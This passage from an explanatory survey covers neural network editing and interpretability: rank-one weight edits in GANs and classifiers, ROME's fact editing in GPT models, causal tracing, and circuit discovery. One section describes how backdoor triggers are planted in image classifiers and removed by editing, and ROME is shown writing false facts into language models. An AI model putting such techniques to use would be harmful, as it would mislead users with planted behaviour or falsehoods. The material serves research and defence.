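The group usually ablated units at every location but inserted doors at one. The difference matters because ablating a unit at every location in every picture is equivalent to editing the weights. The next layer multiplies each unit's activation by a set of weights and adds up the results, so if the activation is zero everywhere, the sums are the same as if those weights were zero. Someone could therefore set these weights to zero for the 20 flawed units and save the edited generator, which would draw the same repaired pictures.

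Bau and colleagues also ablated whole filters, or units, in a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They tested how well it could tell ski resorts from everything else. Ablating four units, which respond to snow, mountains, trees and houses, lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Ablating the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Because the ablations removed whole filters, these results don't show where in a photograph the filters were needed. Finding that out would take ablations at chosen locations.

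No weight edit is equivalent to the door insertion, because the other 63 locations would use the new weights too.

### A layer as a memory

To turn every dome that a generator draws into a spire by overriding activations, someone would have to find the dome in each new picture. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead edited the weights of one layer, so that the new rule applied to every picture the generator produced afterwards.

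Their method treats the layer as a memory, an idea from neural-network research of the 1970s. The input vector at one location is a key, and the output that the layer produces from it is a value:

v = Wk

In the paper's example, a key has 512 entries and a value is a 3-by-3 patch with 256 numbers at each point, or 2,304 numbers in all. This is ordinary convolution described from the input side. Each input location supplies its own key to the shared matrix W, which maps the key to a patch, and overlapping patches sum in the output.

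If all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a memory can be perfect. Let W be the sum of the products vᵢkᵢᵀ. Multiplying by one key gives back exactly its value, because the product of that key with any other is zero. But 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles, and two pictures on a 16-by-16 grid already supply 512 keys. For more keys than that, one chooses the W that makes the total squared error as small as possible. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

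W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ.

If we define V as the trained layer's existing outputs, so that V = W₀K, the layer's weights satisfy the equation automatically, even though nobody trained the generator by solving it. Keeping the error small then means keeping the layer's outputs close to the old ones.

The edit assigns a new value v\* to a chosen key k\*. For the spires, k\* would come from domes and v\* from a spire. The problem is to find the W that minimises

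‖V − WK‖² subject to Wk\* = v\*.

The constraint adds one unknown multiplier for each entry of the value. If Λ is the vector of these multipliers, the condition for the best W becomes

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.

Write C for KKᵀ, which records how often the entries of the keys are large together. Subtracting the equation for W₀ leaves (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Multiplying both sides on the right by C⁻¹, and using the fact that C is symmetric, gives the update:

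W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

To find Λ, put k\* into the update and require the answer v\*:

Λ = (v\* − W₀k\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The weight change is a rank-one edit, meaning a column vector times a row vector. With d = C⁻¹k\*, the edit adds Λ(dᵀk) to the output for any key k. The direction d determines which inputs the edit affects and how strongly, and Λ determines what it adds. The direction d does not depend on the desired value v\*.

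Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, such as normalisation, so the formula for Λ is no longer exact. Bau and colleagues keep the direction d and search for a suitable Λ by gradient descent. If an edit has to cover several different keys, they allow a few directions instead of one. Users of their program copy an object, paste it into one picture, and mark a handful of similar places in other pictures to determine d. In one demonstration, marking four horses' heads was enough to put hats on horses in many poses.

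The memory view works only if neighbouring locations don't depend much on each other. To check this, the group generated small image patches, each from only its own activations, and compared them with patches of the same size cut from complete images. The match was good enough in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and from layer 4 onwards in Progressive GAN.

### How far an edit leaks

An edit aimed at k\* usually changes the output for other keys too. This side effect is leakage. As a fraction of the intended change, the leakage at a key k is

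dᵀk / dᵀk\*.

For example, suppose the target has the two-dimensional key (1, 0) and another location has the key (0.6, 0.8). The simplest rank-one edit uses the target's key as its direction. Since (1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6, the other location receives 60% of the change made at the target.

The correction by C⁻¹ removes this. For these two keys,

C = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64], where the semicolon separates the rows,

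and C⁻¹k\* = (1, −0.75). The product with the target is still 1, but the product with the other key is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

Adding a third location with the key (0, 1) raises the lower right entry of C to 1.64 and changes the direction to (0.82, −0.24). Dividing by 0.82, so that the target again receives exactly the intended change, gives a leakage of 0.37 at the second key and −0.29 at the third. The negative value means that the output at the third key moves opposite to the intended change.

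| Direction of the edit | Change at (1, 0) | Change at (0.6, 0.8) | Change at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Corrected for the first two keys | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Corrected for all three keys | 1 | 0.37 | −0.29 |

No choice of direction could avoid leakage here, because the target is a linear combination of the other two keys: (1, 0) = 5/3 × (0.6, 0.8) − 4/3 × (0, 1). A matrix that left the outputs for those two keys unchanged would also leave the target's output unchanged. The correction instead minimises the sum of the squared leakages, which is 0.36 for the plain edit and 0.22 for the edit corrected for all three keys. It does this partly by changing the output for (0, 1), which the plain edit left unchanged.

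In the middle row, someone who had recorded only two keys would believe that the edit had no side effects, although it would shift a location with the key (0, 1) three-quarters as much as it shifts the target. Leakage also depends on how often each key occurs. If (0.6, 0.8) occurs nine times as often as each of the other two, its leakage falls to 0.09, but the leakage at the rare key (0, 1) grows to −0.64. The method protects common patterns by disturbing rare ones more, and a measurement averaged over many pictures could easily miss the damage.

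If two locations have the same key, the layer gives them the same output under any weights, whether or not the edit is rank-one. So if a church has two domes with identical keys, no edit to this layer's weights can turn the left dome into a spire and keep the right one. An experimenter could still do this for a single picture with an activation intervention, by adding Λ(dᵀk) to the layer's output at the left dome only.

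A weight edit therefore targets an input pattern rather than a location, so it can distinguish locations only to the extent that their keys differ.

Whether the layer counts as modular depends on how we divide it. If we treat each location as a separate mechanism, modularity fails completely, as it does for any convolutional filter. If we divide the layer's behaviour by input pattern, such as domes or trees, its response to one pattern can change without affecting the others when d is at right angles to all the other patterns' keys, and with little effect on them when the leakage is small. But the rules for individual patterns are not mechanisms in the sense of a causal model, because each describes the layer's function for only some of its inputs.

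### Spires, smiles and watermarks

Bau and colleagues compared their edit with two less restricted methods. One changed the same layer without limiting the direction of the change, and the other fine-tuned all the network's weights. Each test used 10,000 images from StyleGAN2. To measure side effects, they masked the part that was supposed to change and compared the rest with the original image using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 means no difference.

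| | Restricted edit | One layer, any direction | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces that smile (78.4% before) | 84.4% | 90.9% | 85.8% |
| Change outside the mouth | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Dome pixels turned into spires | 92.0% | 80.7% | 41.2% |
| Change outside the domes | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Dome pixels turned into trees | 48.7% | 41.3% | 10.2% |
| Change outside the domes | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

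The restricted edit did best on both dome tasks and had by far the smallest side effects on all three tasks. It was the least effective at adding smiles, with a gain of only six percentage points. Judges who compared its smiling faces with those from full fine-tuning found the latter more realistic in only 8.7% of cases.

Some of the change measured outside the masked area may be leakage, caused by other keys that the edit affected, and some may be an ordinary causal effect of the new spire, which the later layers carry into the surrounding sky and walls. To separate the two, one would have to apply the new weights only at the dome's locations, as in an untied copy, and measure how much of the outside change remained.

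Another test compared the weight edit with the earlier method of ablating units. The church generator sometimes produced text resembling stock-photo watermarks. In 1,000 pictures, the group counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Ablating the 30 units that best matched the text left none in the middle and six at the bottom. Ablating 60 units left four at the bottom and began to degrade the rest of the picture. A rank-one edit removed all the watermarks and changed little else.

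Because the units were off at every location, this comparison is between two weight edits. Ablating 30 units removes 30 directions from the next layer's input, each of which must be the axis of a single unit. The rank-one edit changes only one direction, but that direction can be any mixture of units. Its success suggests that the watermark corresponds better to a mixture than to any set of single units. The rank-one edit also relied partly on ablation, because the group used a picture in which ablation had worked as the example of the desired output.

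The most interesting test for causal analysis combined the two kinds of intervention. In a Progressive GAN that generates kitchens, adding a window to a wall also adds a reflection to a shiny tabletop elsewhere in the image. The group made 15 pairs of kitchens by forcing window units on and off, marked the reflections, and searched for a rank-one edit that would swap bright reflections with dim ones. Editing the sixth layer worked best. After the edit, adding windows darkened the tabletops, and removing windows brightened them.

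Here the activation intervention is the cause, and the weight edit changes how the generator responds to it, which is the kind of change Woodward had in mind. But the published evidence that the rest of the generator stayed the same consists of example pictures. The group reported side-effect scores for smiles and domes but not for this edit.

### Rules in classifiers, and a recent successor

In a generator, a user can at least look at the pictures that an edit changes. Santurkar, Tsipras, Bau and colleagues (2021) adapted the same update to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. To get a classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, they took one photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow. They took the keys from the snowy version and the values from the original, so that the edited layer would respond to snow as it had responded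 to road.

The edit used only one example, a police van in snow, but it reduced errors on photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same example didn't help. Weight sharing across locations probably explains part of the edit's wider effect. The layer's weights have no separate entry for police vans, so the edit changes the layer's output for any patch of snow with a similar key, in any photograph.

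For the same reason, the edit might make the model worse at recognising things that snow helps identify, such as skis. Santurkar and colleagues checked this on the 246 of the 50,000 test photographs that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three photographs. Testing this subset separately was sensible, because three errors in 50,000 would have been hard to notice in the overall accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that such an edit may be a poor choice if some classes can't be recognised without the snow.

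A second example concerned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP could classify a household object as an iPod if someone attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. An edit based on one picture, which mapped the written word to a blank area, corrected all of these errors in the test. Fine-tuning the later layers also corrected many of them but caused new mistakes, for example by linking the word to the class used for training.

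For a larger test, the group automatically altered objects in existing photographs, for instance by giving wheels a wooden texture. With three examples from one class, editing often removed more than 20% of the errors in other classes, while fine-tuning usually added errors there. The researchers considered only settings that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. The original method matched keys to values only in the altered area, but here edits worked better when the matching covered the whole picture. The group thinks the unaltered areas help preserve the old behaviour.

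Researchers have since used the update to edit facts in language models, and have continued to work on image classifiers. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses it against backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small visual pattern, the trigger, to some training pictures and giving them a false label. The trained classifier then assigns that label to almost any picture with the trigger. To repair the classifier, Yang and colleagues take the key from a picture with the trigger and the value from the same picture without it. They choose the layer for each edit by estimating where it would help most, whereas many earlier edits used a layer fixed in advance.

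On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, using one pair of pictures lowered the attack's success rate from 99.94% to 1.34%, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 93.67% to 93.65%. On the larger ImageNet, the success rate fell from 87.24% to 1.61%, but accuracy also fell, from 69.05% to 66.77%. Using 20 pairs brought ImageNet accuracy back to 68.84% and reduced the attack's success rate to 0.12%. Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned pictures left the attack's success rate at 21.86%.

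Yang and colleagues argue that repairing a backdoor is safer than adapting a classifier to new conditions such as snow. The trigger appeared in training, so its key is a weighted sum of keys recorded in C. A new key may have a part that no such sum can produce, and they say that an edit based on that key would disturb the old associations. The algebra gives some reason to doubt this, because the recorded keys are all at right angles to the extra part, so an edit directed along that part alone doesn't affect them. The greater danger seems to come from unrecorded keys, such as (0, 1) in the middle row of the leakage table.

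One of their experiments helps show whether an edit changes the response to a pattern wherever it appears or only in one place. They trained a classifier with triggers in the four corners and the centre of the picture, then edited it using a single picture with the trigger at the bottom right. The attack's success rate there fell from 99.74% to 6.36%. At the top left, centre and bottom left, where the edit had no example, it fell from more than 99% to between 8.95% and 9.47%. The repair may have been slightly weaker at those positions because the trigger's keys there were similar, but not identical, to the one at the bottom right. Because the classifier had learned the trigger at all five positions, the experiment doesn't show how well such an edit would carry over to a position missing from the training pictures.

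## Editing a fact in a language model: one token position or all of them

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model usually continues with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of the network that supplies the city by intervening on activations at single token positions. They then edited such facts with the rank-one update from the work on image generators, which changes a weight matrix that the model applies at every position. A later group found that the size of the intervention's effect at a layer hardly predicts how well the edit works there. Most of the evidence is against weight sharing as the explanation, though it seems an obvious one.

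### Tracing a fact

Causal tracing, the method for locating a fact, runs the model three times on one prompt.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the experimenter stores every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, so the model loses most information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. The third run uses the same noisy input, but at one position and one layer the experimenter puts back the activation from the clean run. The rest of the computation proceeds normally. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information that the answer depends on. The measure is

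indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted run with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted run).

Repeating the third run for every position and layer produces a grid of effects. Meng and colleagues averaged such grids over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

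Activations at the prompt's final token also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model's prediction comes from there. The peak in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, was new. In a further test, the group restored the residual stream but held that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, which suggests that the information has to pass through the middle-layer MLPs.

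Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) finds that the pattern is less stable than they reported, and that many individual traces, unlike the averages, don't separate into an early site and a late one.

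### Writing a new fact into one matrix

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the residual stream into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into the output Wk. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats W as a memory, as in the work on image generators, with k as the key and Wk as the value.

To edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key, k\*, for the subject "Space Needle". It runs the model on about 50 short random passages that each end with the subject's name, and averages the keys at the last token.

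Next, ROME finds a value, v\*. With the weights unchanged, it replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector and adjusts this vector by gradient descent to make the model predict "Paris". A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

Finally, ROME changes W so that k\* produces v\*. It uses the same rank-one update that was used for the image generators, with C now estimated from keys in Wikipedia text. There is no nonlinear step between W and the MLP's output, so the formula gives Λ exactly, without a search.

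Edits target the subject's last token because information in these models flows only from left to right, so the activations at "Space" can't depend on "Needle". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this choice in LLaDA-8B, where information flows in both directions. Edits written at the subject's first token, or at an average over its tokens, still succeeded at least 97.5% of the time.

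Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements they compiled. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in essentially every case, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1%. Fine-tuning one layer was just as effective on the edited statement but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model's text then credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before.

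ROME's edits worked best when it took the key from the subject's last token, and they generalised best around layer 18, close to the location identified by causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### One use traced, every use edited

A trace changes one activation in one run, whereas the edit acts wherever the model applies W. At position i, it adds gᵢ(v\* − Wk\*) to the MLP's output, where gᵢ is the leakage fraction for that position's key. If gᵢ is 0.95 at the end of "Needle" and 0.05 at "downtown", most of the change occurs at "Needle", the intended position, but a little also occurs at "downtown", where the model predicts the next word. Even at the intended position, gᵢ is seldom exactly 1, because k\* is an average over many contexts and the key in any one prompt differs slightly from it.

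The trace and the edit also differ in what they insert. A trace takes a value that the model itself produced and restores it in a run damaged by noise, whereas ROME inserts a value optimised to change the answer. This difference would remain even if every position had its own weights.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, it should help in choosing which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) completed correctly before editing. They edited each fact separately at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

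Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the fraction of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

(P after edit − P before edit) / (1 − P before edit),

where P is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Hase and colleagues rescaled the tracing effect in a similar way, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For one prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5. Each restoration covered five adjacent MLP layers. They took the largest effect at any token as the single number for each layer.

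| Predictor of ROME's rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, tracing effects explain another 0.1 percentage points of the variance in edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly worse where tracing effects were stronger (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

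Part of the contrast in the table comes from ROME's high success rate. The average score exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. The choice of layer therefore mostly distinguishes layer 28 from the others, and little other variation is left for tracing to explain. Success on paraphrases varied more. Layer explained 27.9% of that variance, and layer and tracing together explained 30.3%. Tracing was a poor predictor on both measures, but layer explained nearly all the variance only on the first.

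Hase and colleagues also tried other editing aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The aim most like tracing, which they call fact forcing, is to train the model to give the right answer when its input is noisy. When they fine-tuned five layers for this aim, tracing raised the explained variance from 63.4% to 66.6%, the largest gain for any combination of aim and editing method. The main result also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

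### Edits that work in random places

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the part of the network responsible for a behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined this inference for truthfulness in the language model Alpaca-7B. Its attention layers contain 1,024 heads, each of which separately moves information between positions. An earlier method chose the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to each head's output as the model generated text.

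With vectors chosen this way, editing the 16 selected heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones, which seemed to be good evidence that the selected heads were special. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for any given set of heads. Trained edits to the selected heads made the model about as truthful as an edit with no restriction on heads, but trained edits to the random heads that had failed before often did equally well. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were as effective as the unrestricted edit, and none of those five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

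Wang and Veitch edited the model with rank-one weight changes, each adding (a·o)b to a layer's output, where o holds the outputs of all the heads at the current position. They restricted b, but not a, to the chosen heads. A "single-head" edit therefore writes through one head, but its strength can depend on all 32 heads in the layer, which makes the single-head result somewhat less striking.

A successful edit at one place is weak evidence that the place matters unless edits elsewhere fail, and ROME's edits succeed at nearly every tested layer of GPT-J. But these results concern which layer or head to edit, and don't show which token positions matter.

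### What else an edit changes

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, edited GPT-J one fact at a time, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to New York. They then counted how often the model preferred the true answer to the newly inserted one on prompts that the edit should not have affected:

| Test prompt | Before | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
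| A different subject: "The Louvre Museum is located in" | 82.4% | about 80% |
| A different property: "The color of Eiffel Tower is" | 79.7% | 11.9% |
| The edited statement, then the Louvre prompt | 62.0% | 30.4% |

The first prompt doesn't contain the edited name, so the edit affects the answer only through leakage, and only slightly. The damage is much greater when the name is present and W′ receives almost exactly the key that ROME chose. Words after the name can't change the key at its last token, so "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower is painted" produce the same key there, and any edit to W has the same effect at that token in both prompts.

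Much of this damage seems to come through attention. Some heads in the edited model put too much weight on the last token of the edited name. Wang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by replacing the attention weights in the middle and upper layers with those from the unedited model. (Despite their name, attention weights are activations, because the model computes them afresh on every run.) Replacing only the weight from the prompt's final token to the name's last token worked nearly as well.

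Leakage probably matters more on general text, since most of that text doesn't mention the edited subject. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) measures perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's mean perplexity from 17.80 to 44.51, and in extreme cases an edit raised perplexity to tens of millions.

Edits can also interfere with a model's answers to questions that require two facts, such as which language people speak in the country where someone was born. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), the answer to the first step displaced the final answer in 3.2% of cases for unedited GPT-J and in up to 55.8% after ROME edits.

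According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), newer editors such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced the side effects of ROME and its successor MEMIT. *KLOD* (2026) proposes a method that explicitly limits changes to the model's predictions at every earlier position in the sentence while training the model to give the new answer.

### Do shared weights explain the mismatch?

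Weight sharing alone doesn't explain why edits succeed at layers where tracing effects are weak. Tracing tests W at one token position, while editing replaces it with W′ at every position, so an edit could succeed at such a layer because W′ also acts at other positions. But every layer shares its weights across positions, so this would explain the disagreement only if the other positions contributed most at exactly the layers with weak tracing effects.

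Hase and colleagues used the largest tracing effect at any token, which may also explain their result, since that token need not be the one ROME targets. They repeated the analysis with the effect at the subject's last token, where ROME designs its edit, and still found no positive correlation at any layer. However, even in this analysis, W′ acted at every token position.

ROME's own procedure also counts against the explanation. ROME finds v\* before it changes any weights, by replacing one output at one position and searching for a value that changes the answer from that position alone.

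Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a similar mismatch without changing any weights. They used pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" and copied MLP activations from the second prompt into the first. Copying the whole activation vector k had almost no effect on the answer, but copying only its component along one direction, found by gradient search, could change "Paris" to "Rome".

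Copying part of a vector from one prompt to another can change the output more than copying the whole vector. For example, let k be (1, 0) on the first prompt and (−1, 0) on the second, and suppose W ignores the first number and outputs the second. Copying the whole vector from the second prompt into the first turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0), and W's output stays at 0. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (0, −1), and the output becomes −1, a value that neither prompt produces. The first number distinguishes the prompts but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is normally the same on both prompts. Copying along the diagonal changes the second number because the prompts differ in the first. Makelov and colleagues call the path through the second number a dormant pathway.

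They argue that ROME can work in the same way. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits with an intervention along one direction of k. When they removed the part of that direction that W ignores, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not help recall the original fact.

This gives a mechanism for one of Hase and colleagues' explanations, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues see a difficulty, because later layers need the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. They cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) for that damage, but Meng and colleagues had cited the same paper for the finding that changing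 the order of layers makes little difference.

Other evidence suggests that edits often leave the old fact in place. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* finds that the original answer is among the model's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases after ROME edits. This is weak support, since a famous city might rank that high for any question about location. *One Mask to Rule Them All* provides a stronger test, in which removing a single learned set of unedited weights brought back the original fact in roughly 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of fact.

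A worked example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) suggests that editing a fact also changes the route by which the network reaches its answer. When the unedited model completes "Elon Musk was born in", the "South" of "South Africa" becomes the leading candidate at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" is the leading candidate by layer 24.

Hase and colleagues' other explanation is that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing measures which activations carry information about the right answer, while an edit shows where a change can produce another answer. Fact forcing brought the aims of the two methods closer together, but tracing still added only about three points, so the difference in aims can't be the full explanation. The two explanations are compatible, because if edits can override an answer from almost any layer, their success reveals little about which layer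 normally supplies it.

### Using the edited matrix at one position

A more direct test of weight sharing would use W′ at the subject's last token and W everywhere else. The experimenter can make this untied edit by replacing the MLP's output at that token with W′k on each run.

The full experiment would compare this restricted edit with the ordinary one, for each fact and layer, and relate both rewrite scores to the tracing effect at the same token. If sharing explains the mismatch, the restricted edit should often fail where the ordinary edit succeeds, and work best where tracing effects are strong. If either of Hase and colleagues' explanations is right, the restricted edit should do about as well as the ordinary one, even at layers with weak tracing effects. A third run would use W′ at every position except the subject's last token, to test whether leakage alone can change the answer.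 The interaction term can be calculated from the effects of the three edits.

Late layers would be especially informative. At layer 25 of GPT-J, few layers remain to carry a change from the subject to the end of the prompt, yet ROME's average rewrite score was still above 96%. The edited weights might be contributing to that score through a small direct effect at the final token.

The same comparison would show where the side effects come from. On a prompt without the edited name, the restricted edit changes nothing, so any damage from the ordinary edit must come from leakage. On prompts about the Eiffel Tower's colour, the comparison would show how much of the fall from 79.7% to 11.9% comes from the edit at the name's last token.

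No one appears to have published this test for ROME's edits. Makelov and colleagues came closest. They took a patch at one token and derived a rank-one edit that changes the MLP's output at that token by the same amount but also acts at every other token. The patch and the edit differed negligibly in their effects on the model's predictions. This effectively compares changing one use of the weights with changing all of them, and the result is evidence against an explanation based on weight sharing. But they derived their edits from patches between pairs of prompts, rather than from ROME's search for v\*, and didn't compare the results with causal tracing.

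Wang and colleagues ran a partial version of this experiment to study side effects, using prompts that contain the edited statement followed by a question about another subject. They copied MLP outputs from the edited model into the original one, at one position and six layers at a time. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 4.59 percentage points, compared with 5.26 for the full edit. The copied outputs also reflect the edit's effects at earlier positions and layers, so the experiment doesn't isolate a single use of W′.

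## Finding circuits: one node per component or one per position

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for how the model performs one task. Because a component applies the same weights at every token position, researchers who search a whole model for a circuit have to decide whether to treat each component as one node or as a separate node at each position. They often give each component a single score for all positions, whereas causal tracing treats the same MLP at two positions as two separate places to intervene.

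### From network to circuit

A standard test is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The experimenter also needs a counterfactual prompt, such as a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and a number M that measures the behaviour. For IOI, M is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

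The search begins with a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Each component can feed any later one through the residual stream, and each such connection is an edge. In the procedure *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes, researchers patch the edges, or approximate the effect of patching them, to find the ones that matter, then ablate everything outside the circuit. A circuit is faithful if it still reproduces the model's behaviour.

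Exact patching is slow. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that n examples and k components require a number of runs proportional to n × k. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so 500 examples would take 78,000 runs, and there are far more edges than components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate:

M(edge patched) − M(original) ≈ (z\* − z) · ∇M

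Here z is the sending component's output on the original prompt, z\* is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the receiving component's input. If the output is a single number that is 0.5 lower on the counterfactual prompt, and M rises by 4 for each unit increase in the receiving component's input, the estimated effect is −0.5 × 4 = −2. Computing these quantities for every edge takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass for the gradients.

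The outputs and gradients have separate values at every token position, so EAP first produces a score for each position. Researchers then usually add these scores together.

### What the sum hides

Suppose three heads each act at four positions, and an experimenter measures how much M changes after patching each head at one position:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
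| Head A | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Head C | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −8 |

Searches usually rank nodes by the absolute value of their scores. When the scores are summed over positions, head A ranks last and drops out of the circuit, although it matters at two positions. Head B stays in because of its effect at position 1, but the circuit then includes it at three other positions where it does nothing. Head C ranks first even though its largest effect at any one position is smaller than head A's or head B's.

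Zero is the correct effect for head A if the question is what happens when someone patches the whole head. If M starts at 6, patching position 1 raises it to 9, patching position 2 lowers it to 3, and patching both leaves it at 6, provided the two effects don't interact. But the zero is a poor guide to how the model reaches its answer, since the head pushes M up at one position and down at another. On a prompt where the effects were +3 and −1, patching the whole head would change M.

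If the effects do interact, EAP's pooled score leaves out the interaction term, as any sum of separate gradient estimates does.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how often these problems affect a real ranking, using IOI in GPT-2 small. To detect cancellation, they ranked the edges in two ways, adding the scores across positions either before or after taking absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. As a control, they compared lists that the same method produced from different subsets of the data, and these differed by only 3.9%. To detect edges like those of head C, they compared ranking by the sum of absolute scores with ranking by the largest absolute score at any position. Those lists differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control.

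Cancellation may be milder in other settings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured it in five models, using prompts that contain a repeated passage. Adding signed scores across positions cancelled only 7–13% of their total size. Between 64% and 74% of the total came from the position where the model makes its prediction, which left less to cancel at the others. The two findings are compatible because a small overall loss can still reorder the top-ranked edges.

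### Scoring each position

Scoring positions separately takes more than leaving out the final sum, because attention creates edges between positions. At position t, a head compares a query vector from t with a key vector from t and from each earlier position. The comparisons determine how much weight each position receives, and the head's output is the weighted average of the positions' value vectors. (These keys and values are activations inside the attention head, distinct from the keys and values of an edited weight matrix.)

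Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), the method of Haklay and colleagues, therefore adds edges for the query at t and for the key and value at each position that the head reads. To score an edge, PEAP replaces the edge's vector with its counterfactual version, recalculates the head's output at t exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient of M.

Suppose a head gives equal weight to two positions whose values are the numbers 4 and 0, so its output is 2. Replacing the 4 with 0 reduces the output by 2. Replacing the first position's key might instead lower that position's weight from 50% to 25%, which reduces the output by 1. If M rises by 1.5 for each unit of output, the scores are −3 for the value and −1.5 for the key.

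This division is finer than one node per use of the weights. The model computes a position's key for a given head once, but the head reads that key again at every later position. PEAP scores each of these readings separately.

The search builds the circuit backward from the output at the last token. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. When the circuit reaches the desired size, the search removes any nodes with no path back to the input.

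### Aligning prompts of different lengths

Researchers usually average scores over hundreds of prompts. Averaging them position by position is easy when every prompt has the same form, as in the Greater-Than task, where a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. But in other tasks, the seventh token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next.

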